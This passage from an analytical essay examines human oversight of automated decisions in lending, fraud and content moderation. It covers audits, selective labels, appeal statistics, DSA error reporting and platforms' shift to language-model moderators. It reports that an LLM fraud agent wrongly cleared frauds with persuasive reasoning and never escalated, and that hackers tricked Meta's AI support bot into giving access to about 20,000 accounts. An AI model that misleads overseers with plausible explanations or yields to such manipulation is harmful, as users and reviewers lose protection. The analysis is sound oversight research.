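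Another reply is that human review has purposes besides average accuracy. A refused applicant can give a person information the software didn't have. In one of the Dutch draft's examples, an address field is empty because the person's address is protected, and an algorithm produces the wrong result. Platforms reversed 30% of the decisions that EU users appealed, which shows that contesting decisions corrects many mistakes, although the figure doesn't count reversals made by people separately. This supports human review on appeal more than at the first tier, where the reviewer often has only the information the software had. Review on appeal also doesn't help people who never appeal.

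Green would keep oversight, but before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the case through a democratic process. Public review doesn't transfer well to banks, because debating fraud rules openly would help fraudsters. A banking supervisor could examine the evidence in confidence instead.

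### Testing oversight before relying on it

The demand for evidence is the most useful part of Green's proposal, and organizations can meet it without settling the rest of the argument. The Dutch authority suggests having assessors decide some cases before they see the algorithm's output, then comparing their decisions with that output. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025) reports that the authority also recommends tracking how often assessors overrule the algorithm and planting misleading outputs.

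Suppose a lender gives its underwriters 300 old applications with known correct answers, and has deliberately changed the software's recommendation to a wrong one in 60 of them. The underwriters correct 30 of the 60 wrong recommendations (50%) and wrongly reverse 12 of the 240 correct ones (5%). Whether that is good enough depends on how often the software errs in actual use.

| Software's error rate | Mistakes corrected per 1,000 cases | Correct decisions spoiled | Net effect |
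|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 40 | 60 fewer mistakes |
| 10% | 50 | 45 | 5 fewer mistakes |
| 4% | 20 | 48 | 28 more mistakes |

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, these underwriters help only while the software is wrong more than about 9% of the time. A lender would have to repeat the test whenever it improved the software, because underwriters who used to help could start doing harm without changing how they work.

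Firms have a reason to avoid such tests, because a bad result would be evidence that their human involvement isn't meaningful and that their decisions are therefore solely automated. In its draft, the ICO asks firms to record how a person was involved, but a record that an underwriter opened a file doesn't show that she would have noticed an error in it. Regulators could change the incentive by accepting a claim of human involvement only from firms that have tested it. A lender that failed the test could keep using its score by relying on the contract exception and offering refused applicants a proper appeal. The appeal would probably help them more than an underwriter who approves 400 refusals an hour.

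## Finding out whether the thresholds are wrong

Tests of reviewers cover only the cases that reach a reviewer. To judge the thresholds, a firm also has to know how the other cases turned out, and it usually doesn't. This makes the sixth assumption behind tiered review, that errors in unreviewed cases come to light, the hardest to check.

### What a firm never learns

Suppose a lender's software gives self-employed applicants a 25% chance of default when the true figure is 10%. The lender declines anyone whose predicted chance of default is above one in six, so these applicants never get a loan and can't prove the software wrong by repaying one. Similarly, suppose a platform's classifier hasn't encountered a hateful slang term before and scores posts containing it at 0.01. Nobody flags or reviews the posts, so the platform's records show them as harmless.

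Researchers call this gap in the data "selective labels" because a firm's own decisions determine which true outcomes it sees. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where nobody finds out how a detained defendant would have behaved if the judge had released him. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists credit, financial auditing and content moderation among the fields with the same problem. These fields differ in which kind of error stays hidden.

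| Decision | What the firm learns | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Loan | Whether approved borrowers repay | Declined applicants who would have repaid |
| Card payment | Which approved payments customers later dispute | Honest payments it blocked |
| Money-laundering alert | What investigators find in the alerts they work | Laundering below the alert threshold |
| Post | What reviewers, reports and appeals turn up | Violations that nobody reported |

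Retraining can make the errors permanent. The lender trains its next model on approved borrowers, who include almost no self-employed people, so nothing corrects the 25%. The platform may do worse if it treats unreviewed posts as harmless when it trains its next classifier. If 300 of 1,000 posts with the slang term were violations, the platform would still use all 1,000 as examples of acceptable speech, and the new classifier would give posts with the term even lower violation scores. Testing the new model on the same records won't reveal the problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems* cites studies which found that testing credit models on approved applicants misstates the models' accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

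Statisticians can correct for unrepresentative data, for example by giving more weight to reviewed cases that resemble the unreviewed ones. But De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail here, even when the data contain everything the decision-maker knew. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates only by assuming that the recorded data explain which outcomes are missing, and that every kind of case had some chance of being observed. A fixed threshold violates the second assumption because no case below it goes to a reviewer.

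*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops the idea that differences between staff can help fill in some of the missing outcomes. Suppose a lender randomly assigns 1,000 applicants to each of two underwriters. The lenient one approves 800, of whom 40 default, and the strict one approves 600, of whom 18 default. If the lenient underwriter would also have approved everyone the strict one did, the extra 200 borrowers account for 22 defaults, or 11%. That is below the break-even rate of one in six, so the strict underwriter was declining profitable loans. This comparison can't be used to estimate the default rate among applicants both would decline.

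### Random audits

The direct way to check the thresholds is to have people investigate a random sample of automatic decisions. A random audit can cover everything the software decided, whereas below-threshold testing, which U.S. Bank used and then abandoned, samples only the alerts just under the limit.

To estimate a true error rate *p* to within a margin *m* with 95% confidence, a firm needs to audit about 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*² cases. Estimating a 1% rate to within half a point takes about 1,500 cases, and estimating a 0.1% rate to within 0.05 points takes about 15,000. At €5 a case, that is €7,500 or €75,000. The firm should expect to find about 15 errors in each audit, and it can use that number to plan any audit meant to estimate a small rate to within half its value. The total number of decisions hardly matters, so a platform with a billion posts needs a sample of about the same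 size as one with a million.

Showing that an error rate is below some limit can take fewer audits. If 300 audited cases contain no errors, the firm can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. For a limit of 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 cases without an error.

Firms know much more about their wrongful removals than about the violations they miss, because missed violations are rarer and so take more audits to measure. In the first section's table, 10% of the automatically removed posts were harmless, and about 140 audits would measure that rate to within five percentage points. Only 0.04% of the posts below the lower threshold were violations, and measuring that rate to within half its value would take about 38,000 audits, or about 320 hours at 30 seconds each.

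A firm can find more errors with fewer audits by sampling more heavily where it expects them. If 30 of the 40 missed violations were among the 4,500 posts closest to the threshold, 2,500 audits there would find about 17 of them, whereas 5,000 audits spread evenly over all posts would find two. The firm then has to weight the results to reflect how heavily it sampled each range. It also has to keep sampling the lowest-scoring posts, because posts with the new slang term would be among them.

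Auditors make mistakes too, and when violations are rare, the harmless posts they wrongly report can outnumber the real violations. If they mistake 1% of harmless posts for violations, they will report roughly 1,000 violations in a set of 99,500 posts that contains only 40. A second person should therefore check every error an audit finds, which adds little work because there are few of them.

Auditing refused loans costs more, because the only sure way to learn whether a declined applicant would have repaid is to make the loan. The earlier lender loses half the loan on a default and earns a tenth otherwise, so a €1,000 loan to someone with a 30% chance of default has an expected loss of €80. Estimating the group's default rate to within five percentage points would take about 320 such loans, which would cost about €26,000 and take a long time to produce results. Applicants just past the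 threshold are cheaper to test, with an expected loss of €20 per loan at a 20% chance of default.

### Permission to automate that runs out

Audits also go out of date. A fraud team's March audit of its approvals doesn't cover a scam that began in May. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proposes letting software decide cases in a given score range without human review only while recent audits support it.

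1. The team sets an error limit, such as 2% fraud among automatically approved payments, and a list of candidate thresholds.
2. It audits a random share of all payments. The results arrive after a delay.
3. For each candidate threshold, it calculates the highest fraud rate that is still reasonably consistent with the audits.
4. It adds an allowance for change, which is the fastest rise in risk it considers possible per day multiplied by the average age of the audits in days.
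5. If the total is within the limit, the software may approve every payment up to that threshold. The team uses the highest threshold that passes, and applies a similar test to automatic blocking. Analysts decide everything else.

On one day in Deng's tests, the team had 6,643 audits, on average 15 days old, which had found 85 frauds, or 1.28%. The highest plausible rate was 1.91%, so with no allowance for change in the fraud rate, the software could approve payments scored up to 0.037. It approved 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments. Analysts decided the other 490 and audited 308 of the approved ones, for a total of 798 reviews. Fraud among the approved payments turned out to be 1.48%. However, this threshold would have failed if the team had allowed for a rise of just 0.01 percentage points a day.

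To simulate audits and delays, Deng used three public datasets in which the true outcomes are known. A period is a day for the online payments, an hour for the card payments and one of the dataset's own time steps for the bitcoin transactions.

| | Online payments | Card payments | Bitcoin transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud limit for automatic approval | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Share audited | 10% | 20% | 30% |
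| Decided automatically, no allowance for change | 84% | 67% | 81% |
| Reviewed by people, including audits | 24% | 46% | 43% |
| Fraud among automatic approvals | 1.4% | 0.013% | 1.9% |
| Decided automatically, if risk may rise by 2.5% of the limit each period | 5% | 5% | 60% |

Audits take up the time of the same analysts that automation is meant to free. For online payments, auditing 5% of cases left people with 27% of the work, because there was too little evidence to automate more. Auditing 10% reduced this to 23%, but auditing 30% raised it to 38%. Delays in getting audit results also limit automation. With 10% of the card payments audited, the evidence supported automation in 25% of cases tested when results were immediate and in 3% when they took seven hours.

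Deng also tested a simpler method, which set thresholds once from early audits and never changed them. It required fewer reviews than fresh audits did for card payments (29%) and bitcoin (39%), and slightly more for online payments (26%). It also kept overall fraud within the limit in all three datasets, despite whatever changes in fraud they contained. The results therefore don't show that fresh audits are better, though their extra caution would help if fraud changed suddenly.

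The weak point is the allowance for change, which the team has to choose largely by judgement. Deng proves that some such assumption is unavoidable, because past audits can't guarantee today's fraud rate if fraud may change without limit. In simulations where the risk had risen just above the limit, a team that allowed for no change wrongly authorised automation up to 99.96% of the time, compared with at most about 4% for a team with the right allowance. When Deng tried to derive an allowance from past data, the estimates were 8 to 16 times the error limit, too large to permit any automation.

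A further test on synthetic bank account applications failed. Deng had specified beforehand that all automation should stop once the allowance reached 10% of the limit per month. It stayed at 99%, because the audits were only a month old and so used up little of the limit. A firm therefore can't copy another's allowance and expect it to work as an alarm. The method also limits the number of frauds rather than their value. Among the automatically approved card payments, fraud's share of the money was about three times its share of the transactions.

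### What appeals reveal

Appeals cost less than audits because the people affected find the mistakes. But the success rate of appeals varies widely. Apple reversed its decision in only 8 of 370 appeals about App Store accounts, or 2% (Rijo, 2026, *Apple pulled App Store ads that had served 12.3 million impressions*), compared with 30% across platforms in the EU.

Outside bodies overturn more decisions. Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, settles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and other platforms. In the year to March 2026, it overturned 59% of the roughly 2,900 decisions for which it could examine the content, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). In another 7,378 cases, the platform didn't supply the content and the Centre found for the user by default. Counting those cases as overturned would raise the rate to 88%. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*,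 by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights, a similar body in Berlin where some of them work, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84% of concluded cases and in 72% of those with a substantive legal review.

An overturn rate can change while the error rate stays the same, because people choose what to appeal. In the hypothetical example below, a platform removes a million posts, 100,000 of them wrongly, and decides every appeal correctly.

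| | Wrong removals appealed | Correct removals appealed | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appealing is easy | 20,000 (20%) | 27,000 (3%) | 43% |
| Appealing is hard | 10,000 (10%) | 4,500 (0.5%) | 69% |

The true error rate is 10% in both rows. The overturn rate rises because obstacles deter people with weak cases more than people with strong ones. Meta has promised the EU easier access to its complaints system, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Its overturn rate could therefore change even if its moderation doesn't. The high overturn rates in Meta's cross-check queue also reflected how cases were selected, though an algorithm selected those cases.

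Campaign groups also choose which cases to dispute. More than 1,000 of the disputes that Appeals Centre Europe reviewed in the year to March came from three organisations that collect hate speech, and it overturned the platform's decision in 68% of them. Another group sent hundreds of disputes about racist comments after one football match, and the Centre overturned the platform's decision in all 20 that it had reviewed.

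The overturn rate for the year to September 2026 was 74%, according to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026). Scams, a category the Centre began accepting in December 2025, explain only a small part of the rise, because the rate would still have been about 71% without them. The other cases may have changed as well, or the platforms may have got worse, but the published rates aren't enough to tell which.

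Platforms influence the figures by deciding which content to hand over. The Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts but got the relevant content in fewer than 150. It overturned the platform's decision in 35% of those. If platforms supply content mainly when their decision is easy to defend, the Centre would have overturned a higher share had it received the content for every dispute.

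Missed violations are even harder to count this way, because somebody first has to see the post, recognise it as a violation and report it. Someone threatened in a closed group may never know about the threat, and no customer will complain that a bank failed to notice money laundering.

Reinstatements can give a rough minimum for wrongful removals. TikTok's reinstatements in early 2026 equaled about 5% of the videos it removed. If those reinstatements were correct, at least that share of removals were mistakes, and the figure leaves out mistakes that nobody contested.

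Appeals are most useful for deciding where to audit. The Centre found that the platform had wrongly left up hate speech, mostly in Slovak, in 84% of the reviewed disputes from digiQ, a Slovak group. That is a good reason to draw a random sample in Slovak, though it doesn't measure how often platforms miss Slovak hate speech. The firm also has to act on what it learns. Eder and colleagues report that TikTok content was ultimately handled as User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of cases, compared with around 13% for Meta's platforms.

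### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The Act requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. A common template, in force since July 2025, includes accuracy, precision and recall. According to Trujillo and colleagues, in the first reports to use it, X reported a recall of 0.9865, TikTok 0.938, Facebook 0.52 and YouTube 0.0015.

Those figures probably don't measure the same thing. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, TikTok also reported that automation handled 93.8% of violating content and that 97.6% of those decisions were later confirmed. These percentages are the same as its reported recall and precision, so its recall seems to be the software's share of all the violations TikTok found, which leaves out those that nobody found.

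Under that definition, a platform can improve its figure by looking less hard for violations. In the first section's table, the software's true recall is 45%, but its share of the violations found is 90 out of 160, or 56%. If the platform cut its reviewers until they found only six violations instead of 70, that share would rise to 94%, even though the software caught no more than before.

Accuracy has the same problem. Facebook's 1.00 makes sense if the company counted the vast number of harmless posts that its systems correctly left alone. TikTok's 0.918 is almost the lowest value that its precision and recall allow, which suggests that it counted hardly any such posts. Snapchat reported a precision of 0.94, a recall of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.84, which can't all describe one set of decisions. If its software caught 950 of 1,000 violations at that precision, it missed 50 and wrongly removed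 about 61 harmless posts. Its accuracy would then be at least 0.895, and higher if it correctly left any harmless posts up. Snapchat may have averaged figures from different countries or samples.

Facebook ranks near the bottom of the platforms by recall, possibly only because it counted more of what it missed. Figures broken down by language would help show where thresholds are wrong, but only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead.

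Even the number of decisions is uncertain. YouTube reported taking 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative, but submitted records of only 170,000 to the EU's public database. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation, yet marked none of their records in the database as fully automated. The European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* describes a meeting on 2 December 2026 at which platforms and regulators discussed such inconsistencies and data quality.

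Calculating recall requires an estimate of the violations that nobody found, so stricter formatting rules won't make it comparable. The Commission could require each platform to audit a random sample of all user posts and to publish the sample size, the definition of a violation and the margin of error. With violations as rare as in the first section's table, reviewing a sample of 38,000 posts in each of the 24 languages would take about 7,700 hours at 30 seconds a post, or a year's work for four to five full-time reviewers.

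## Replacing human reviewers with language models

A firm could give the cases in its review band to a language model instead of a person. Meta has done this on a large scale in 2026, and researchers are testing models that investigate fraud alerts. A model is faster and cheaper than a person. Whether it can replace a person depends partly on whether it catches or repeats the mistakes of the software that flagged the case.

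### Meta's plan

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would move content enforcement to more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside firms. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools use large language models and that the outside firms include Accenture.

Meta says it will switch to "AI-first enforcement" only where the software has consistently beaten its existing systems in every test. People will still write the rules, train and check the models, and make the decisions with the most at stake. Its two examples of such decisions are reports to law enforcement and the final decision on an appeal against a disabled account. The examples don't include appeals against the removal of a single post, which EU law doesn't let a platform leave to software alone. Users elsewhere may have no such guarantee.

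In Meta's early tests, one system found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Another stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. The software also recognised a stolen account from a login in a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile, each of which might look harmless to a person. Combining many small clues is different from judging satire, so these results are weak evidence of how well the systems would handle cases where reviewers need context.

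By June, language models were handling half of the review requests that used to go to people, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. Meta planned to raise the share to 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The newspaper's sources said the change would save billions of dollars and help pay for Meta's investment in AI. Meta denied that cost was the reason and cited better quality.

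Some of the job losses came before this plan. In 2025 Telus, a contractor that moderated content for Meta in Barcelona, laid off 2,062 workers, citing the end of its Meta contract. According to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026), a union has asked a court to cancel the layoffs, alleging that they were retaliation against workers for exercising their rights.

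### Thirteen percent fewer mistakes

*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reproduces a statement Meta gave the Guardian in November 2026, in which the company said its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average when enforcing its rules and find 10% more violations. Suppose people remove 1,000 posts, 100 of them by mistake. If the 13% refers to the number of mistakes, the software would wrongly remove 87 posts and correctly remove 990. Its precision would be about 92%, compared with 90% for people, so about one in twelve of its removals would still be a mistake.

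Meta employees gave the Guardian a very different account. One described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff, according to Heer's *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (2026). Others said the software misses nuance, especially in languages other than English, and removes posts that break no rules. They also said users now have a harder time getting mistakes fixed. In June, an insider had made a similar complaint to the Financial Times and said the rollout had too little oversight for its speed, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*.

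Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), a bdnews24 news report. The monthly average of recorded takedowns rose about sixfold, but the count depends on which cases reach the group, and some of the takedowns may have been correct.

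Meta and its employees could both be right. Suppose 70 of the 100 human mistakes are in widely used languages and 30 are in all the others. If the software makes 45 mistakes in the first group and 42 in the second, it makes 13% fewer overall but 40% more in the less common languages. An employee who handles complaints in one of those languages would see only the increase. This pattern is plausible because models lost more accuracy than confidence outside English in the earlier tests by Du and colleagues.

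The number of wrongful removals also depends on how many posts Meta reviews. If software is so cheap that Meta reviews three times as many, the 87 wrongful removals become 261, even though the software is more accurate than people. Mistakes may also last longer with fewer staff to correct them.

To settle the question, Meta would have to give the same random sample of posts to the software and to its ordinary reviewers, and have experts who know the language judge each post without seeing either decision. It would also have to publish the rates of wrongful removals and missed violations for each language and type of violation. If 10% of the reviewers' removals and 8.7% of the software's were wrong, the test would need about 7,900 removals by each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Meta would need that many in every language it wanted to make the claim about.

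The employees' evidence would need to include how many removals the team checked and how it chose them. Without that information, finding ten bad removals in a week means little.

Meta says it compares the software's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. If it treats their decisions as the right answers, the software's correct decisions count as errors whenever the reviewers are wrong. Meta also gave the same figures, 13% and 10%, in June and November. Around June it told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, so it isn't clear which model the figures describe.

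The Oversight Board's leaders had asked for more openness soon after the March announcement. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues urged Meta to publish its test results and show how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. They thought the plan could bring large benefits, including better moderation in languages that Meta has served badly.

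### TikTok's cuts

TikTok put more than 400 London jobs at risk in 2025 in a restructuring of its trust and safety teams. A committee of British MPs said that relying more on AI "directly contradicts" the company's earlier emphasis on human moderators, The Independent reported. TikTok answered that the changes would make moderation faster and more effective "through the use of AI, third parties and specialist teams", according to Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation* (2025). The MPs complained that the company had not shared the data or the risk assessment behind this claim.

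A TikTok spokesperson said the company removes over 99% of violating content before anyone reports it, and more than 90% before anyone views it. Both percentages count only the violations TikTok removes, so neither would necessarily fall if it missed more of them after the cuts.

*TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them through automated detection. The rest still came to as many as 5.6 million videos. Removal figures also leave out a large part of a moderator's work, clearing harmless videos that the software has flagged.

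Not all of the jobs went to software. In Dublin, TikTok planned to create 320 posts while cutting others, for a net loss of about 300 workers (The Irish Times, *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin*, 2026). *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that the platforms are also moving some of the work elsewhere. If moderation gets better or worse after these cuts, it will be hard to say how much of the change is due to AI.

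### YouTube in 2020

In March 2020, YouTube began moderating with far fewer people after sending many of its reviewers home because of the pandemic. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the company chose to let software remove more videos without review rather than limit removals to what its remaining reviewers could handle, which would have left more violations up.

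The table combines YouTube's figures with those in TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* and Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 or 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
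| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

TheWrap reports 5.6 million removals in the first quarter, while a later article by Tubefilter (2020) reports 6.1 million. YouTube says removals more than doubled, which fits only the lower figure.

The reinstated videos were only 1.4% of those removed, but users appealed fewer than 3% of removals. YouTube also says its reviewers clear millions of videos flagged by the software in a typical quarter. Without those reviewers, the software would have removed many such videos, so the number of wrongful removals was probably far higher than 161,000.

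To prepare for this, YouTube mostly stopped issuing strikes for videos removed without human review and assigned extra staff to appeals. By September it was bringing more reviewers back. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that the machines "couldn’t be as precise as humans", and that people were especially needed for hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation.

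YouTube also lowered its removal thresholds for violent extremism and child safety, deliberately accepting more mistakes. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000, and some of the errors came from the lower thresholds rather than the change in reviewers. The software of 2020 was also much less capable than today's language models, so we can't predict from this episode how well Meta's will do. But whenever a firm drops the first human review, an appeal becomes a user's first chance to reach a person, and most people don't appeal.

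### Consistency, speed and sparing moderators

Human reviewers disagree with each other, as they did about the speech in Pakistan's parliament. A model usually makes the same decision about the same post, so it treats users more consistently, and a firm that discovers a mistake can correct it everywhere at once.

A language model can repeat the same mistake across every post it reviews until someone corrects it. If human reviewers each misjudge 10% of posts at random, they will get about 100 wrong out of 1,000 copies of a harmless joke. A model that misunderstands the joke may get all 1,000 wrong. People can also exploit a consistent mistake. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that hackers got into about 20,000 Instagram accounts by tricking Meta's AI support bot. That bot handled account problems rather than posts, but a trick that works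 on a reviewing model could also work thousands of times before anyone notices.

Speed is a better argument for using language models. No Urdu-speaking reviewer ever got to the post about the Taliban, and Meta says its new systems can add capacity in any language as needed. In such a case, a fairly good review within a minute would have been better than waiting for an excellent one.

Cheaper review also widens the band of cases worth reviewing, but only modestly. In the earlier example, reviewers who misjudged 10% of posts and cost 0.1 per post justified a band from 0.054 to 0.615. If a model makes as many mistakes but costs only 0.001 per post, the band runs from about 0.027 to 0.69. An even cheaper model would hardly change this, because mistakes already account for nearly all of the cost of using it, so the firm would need a more accurate reviewer to widen the band much further.

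The strongest moral argument for replacing human moderators is that the work can harm them. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, told the Big Issue that she saw terrorism, rape, self-harm and the sexual exploitation of children. The EFF, a digital rights group, acknowledged in 2020 that human moderation has high social costs, but called it indispensable because automated tools misread context. Language models handle context much better than the tools of 2020 did, so that objection is weaker now.

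Meta plans to give repetitive reviews of graphic content to software, which makes sense when the image alone shows whether a post breaks the rules. But in the Al-Shifa case, whether the graphic video should stay up depended on what it documented. A platform could spare a reviewer from graphic footage by showing her a written description first, but if a model wrote the description, she might never learn what it had misunderstood.

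### Models that investigate fraud alerts

In finance, a language model can investigate an alert before an analyst sees it. It looks up the payment and the accounts involved, compares them with past cases, and writes a verdict with reasons. This could save banks a lot of staff time. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) cites an industry estimate that false alerts take up about 27% of the working hours of financial crime teams.

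Sharma tested such an agent on PaySim, a synthetic set of mobile payments. A conventional classifier scored the payments first. The agent then investigated 60 with scores between 0.2 and 0.8, half of them frauds. It could look up four things:

- the details of the payment
- the classifier's score and the five factors that influenced it most
- how the two accounts were connected to others
- how closely the payment resembled known frauds and known honest payments

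The agent could answer "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate", and it got 39 of the 60 cases right. Labelling every payment with a classifier score of at least 0.5 as fraud would have got 43 right. The agent's answer differed from the classifier's in eight cases, correcting two mistakes and introducing six. With so few disagreements, the difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the investigation helped.

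All eight changes were from "fraud" to "not fraud", and each time the agent relied on the payment's resemblance to legitimate ones. In one case, the classifier gave a withdrawal of about 412,000 a score of 0.677. The agent called that score "the strongest piece of evidence" and noted that nine different accounts had sent money to the recipient. It still cleared the fraudulent withdrawal because the most similar legitimate payment was a closer match than the most similar fraudulent one. The agent's explanations for this and its other wrong changes were coherent, so they could have misled an analyst who judged the agent by its reasoning.

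The sample makes the agent look worse than it might be in practice. Half of the test cases were frauds, compared with about 0.18% of the payments with middling scores in the full test data. The agent wrongly cleared six of 30 frauds and rightly cleared two of 30 honest payments. At the same rates, it would miss about 36 more frauds in 100,000 middling cases but remove about 6,700 false alarms. The bank would benefit if a missed fraud costs less than about 185 times as much as a false alarm. These rates are based on far too few cleared cases to be reliable, but a bank should test an agent on a realistic mix of cases before it rejects or adopts one.

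The agent never chose to escalate a case, so Sharma added a rule that sent a case to a person if the agent disagreed with the classifier and the score was at most 0.35 or at least 0.65. The rule sent two cases to a person, and the agent had got both wrong. Its accuracy on the other 58 was 67%, still below the classifier's 72% on all 60. Sharma devised the rule after seeing the results, so it needs a test on new cases.

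Newer models would probably do better. Sharma used Llama 3.3 70B, which is much weaker than the best models of 2026.

### When both models make the same mistake

The classifier got 17 of Sharma's 60 cases wrong, and the agent repeated 15 of those mistakes. On the 43 cases the classifier got right, the agent was wrong six times. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the agent would have got two or three of the 17 wrong instead of 15.

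The agent had seen the classifier's score and had been instructed to treat it as the strongest single signal. Some of the cases may also have been hard for any reviewer. The test can't separate these causes, but a version that hid the score would help. Seeing a score can also influence human reviewers, so they can share the classifier's errors too.

A reviewer that makes the same mistakes as the software it checks is less useful than you would expect from its accuracy. In a hypothetical example, software flags 1,000 posts for removal, 100 of them wrongly. A second reviewer checks them all, and a specialist who makes no mistakes settles every disagreement.

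| | Language model | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals it objects to | 20 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Correct removals it objects to | 30 of 900 | 150 of 900 |
| Accuracy on its own | 89% | 82% |
| Cases sent to the specialist | 50 | 220 |
| Wrong removals that remain | 80 | 30 |

The model is more accurate than the person and sends the specialist less than a quarter as many cases, but it leaves nearly three times as many wrongful removals in place. The model would do better on a test like Meta's, which compares the average accuracy of people and software. A firm choosing a second reviewer also needs to know how often each candidate catches the first system's mistakes.

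Meta trained its models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, so the models may have learned the reviewers' mistakes too. The risk would grow if Meta used Muse Spark both to flag posts and to review them, because a model that misread a slang term when flagging a post would misread it again in review. Fewer human reviews would also give Meta fewer new decisions to train on, and decisions from appeals cover only posts whose authors complained.

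A firm can reduce the overlap between the two models' mistakes by using a reviewing model from a different developer and hiding the first model's score from it. Neither step guarantees that the mistakes will be independent, because different models may have learned from much the same text. The firm therefore has to measure how often both models are wrong about the same case.

Sending people only the cases where two models disagree won't reveal this. In Sharma's test, the agent and the classifier agreed on 52 cases and were both wrong on 15 of them (29%), and the routing rule sent none of those 15 to a person. A firm that replaces its first-line reviewers should keep enough of them to check a random sample of the cases where its models agree.
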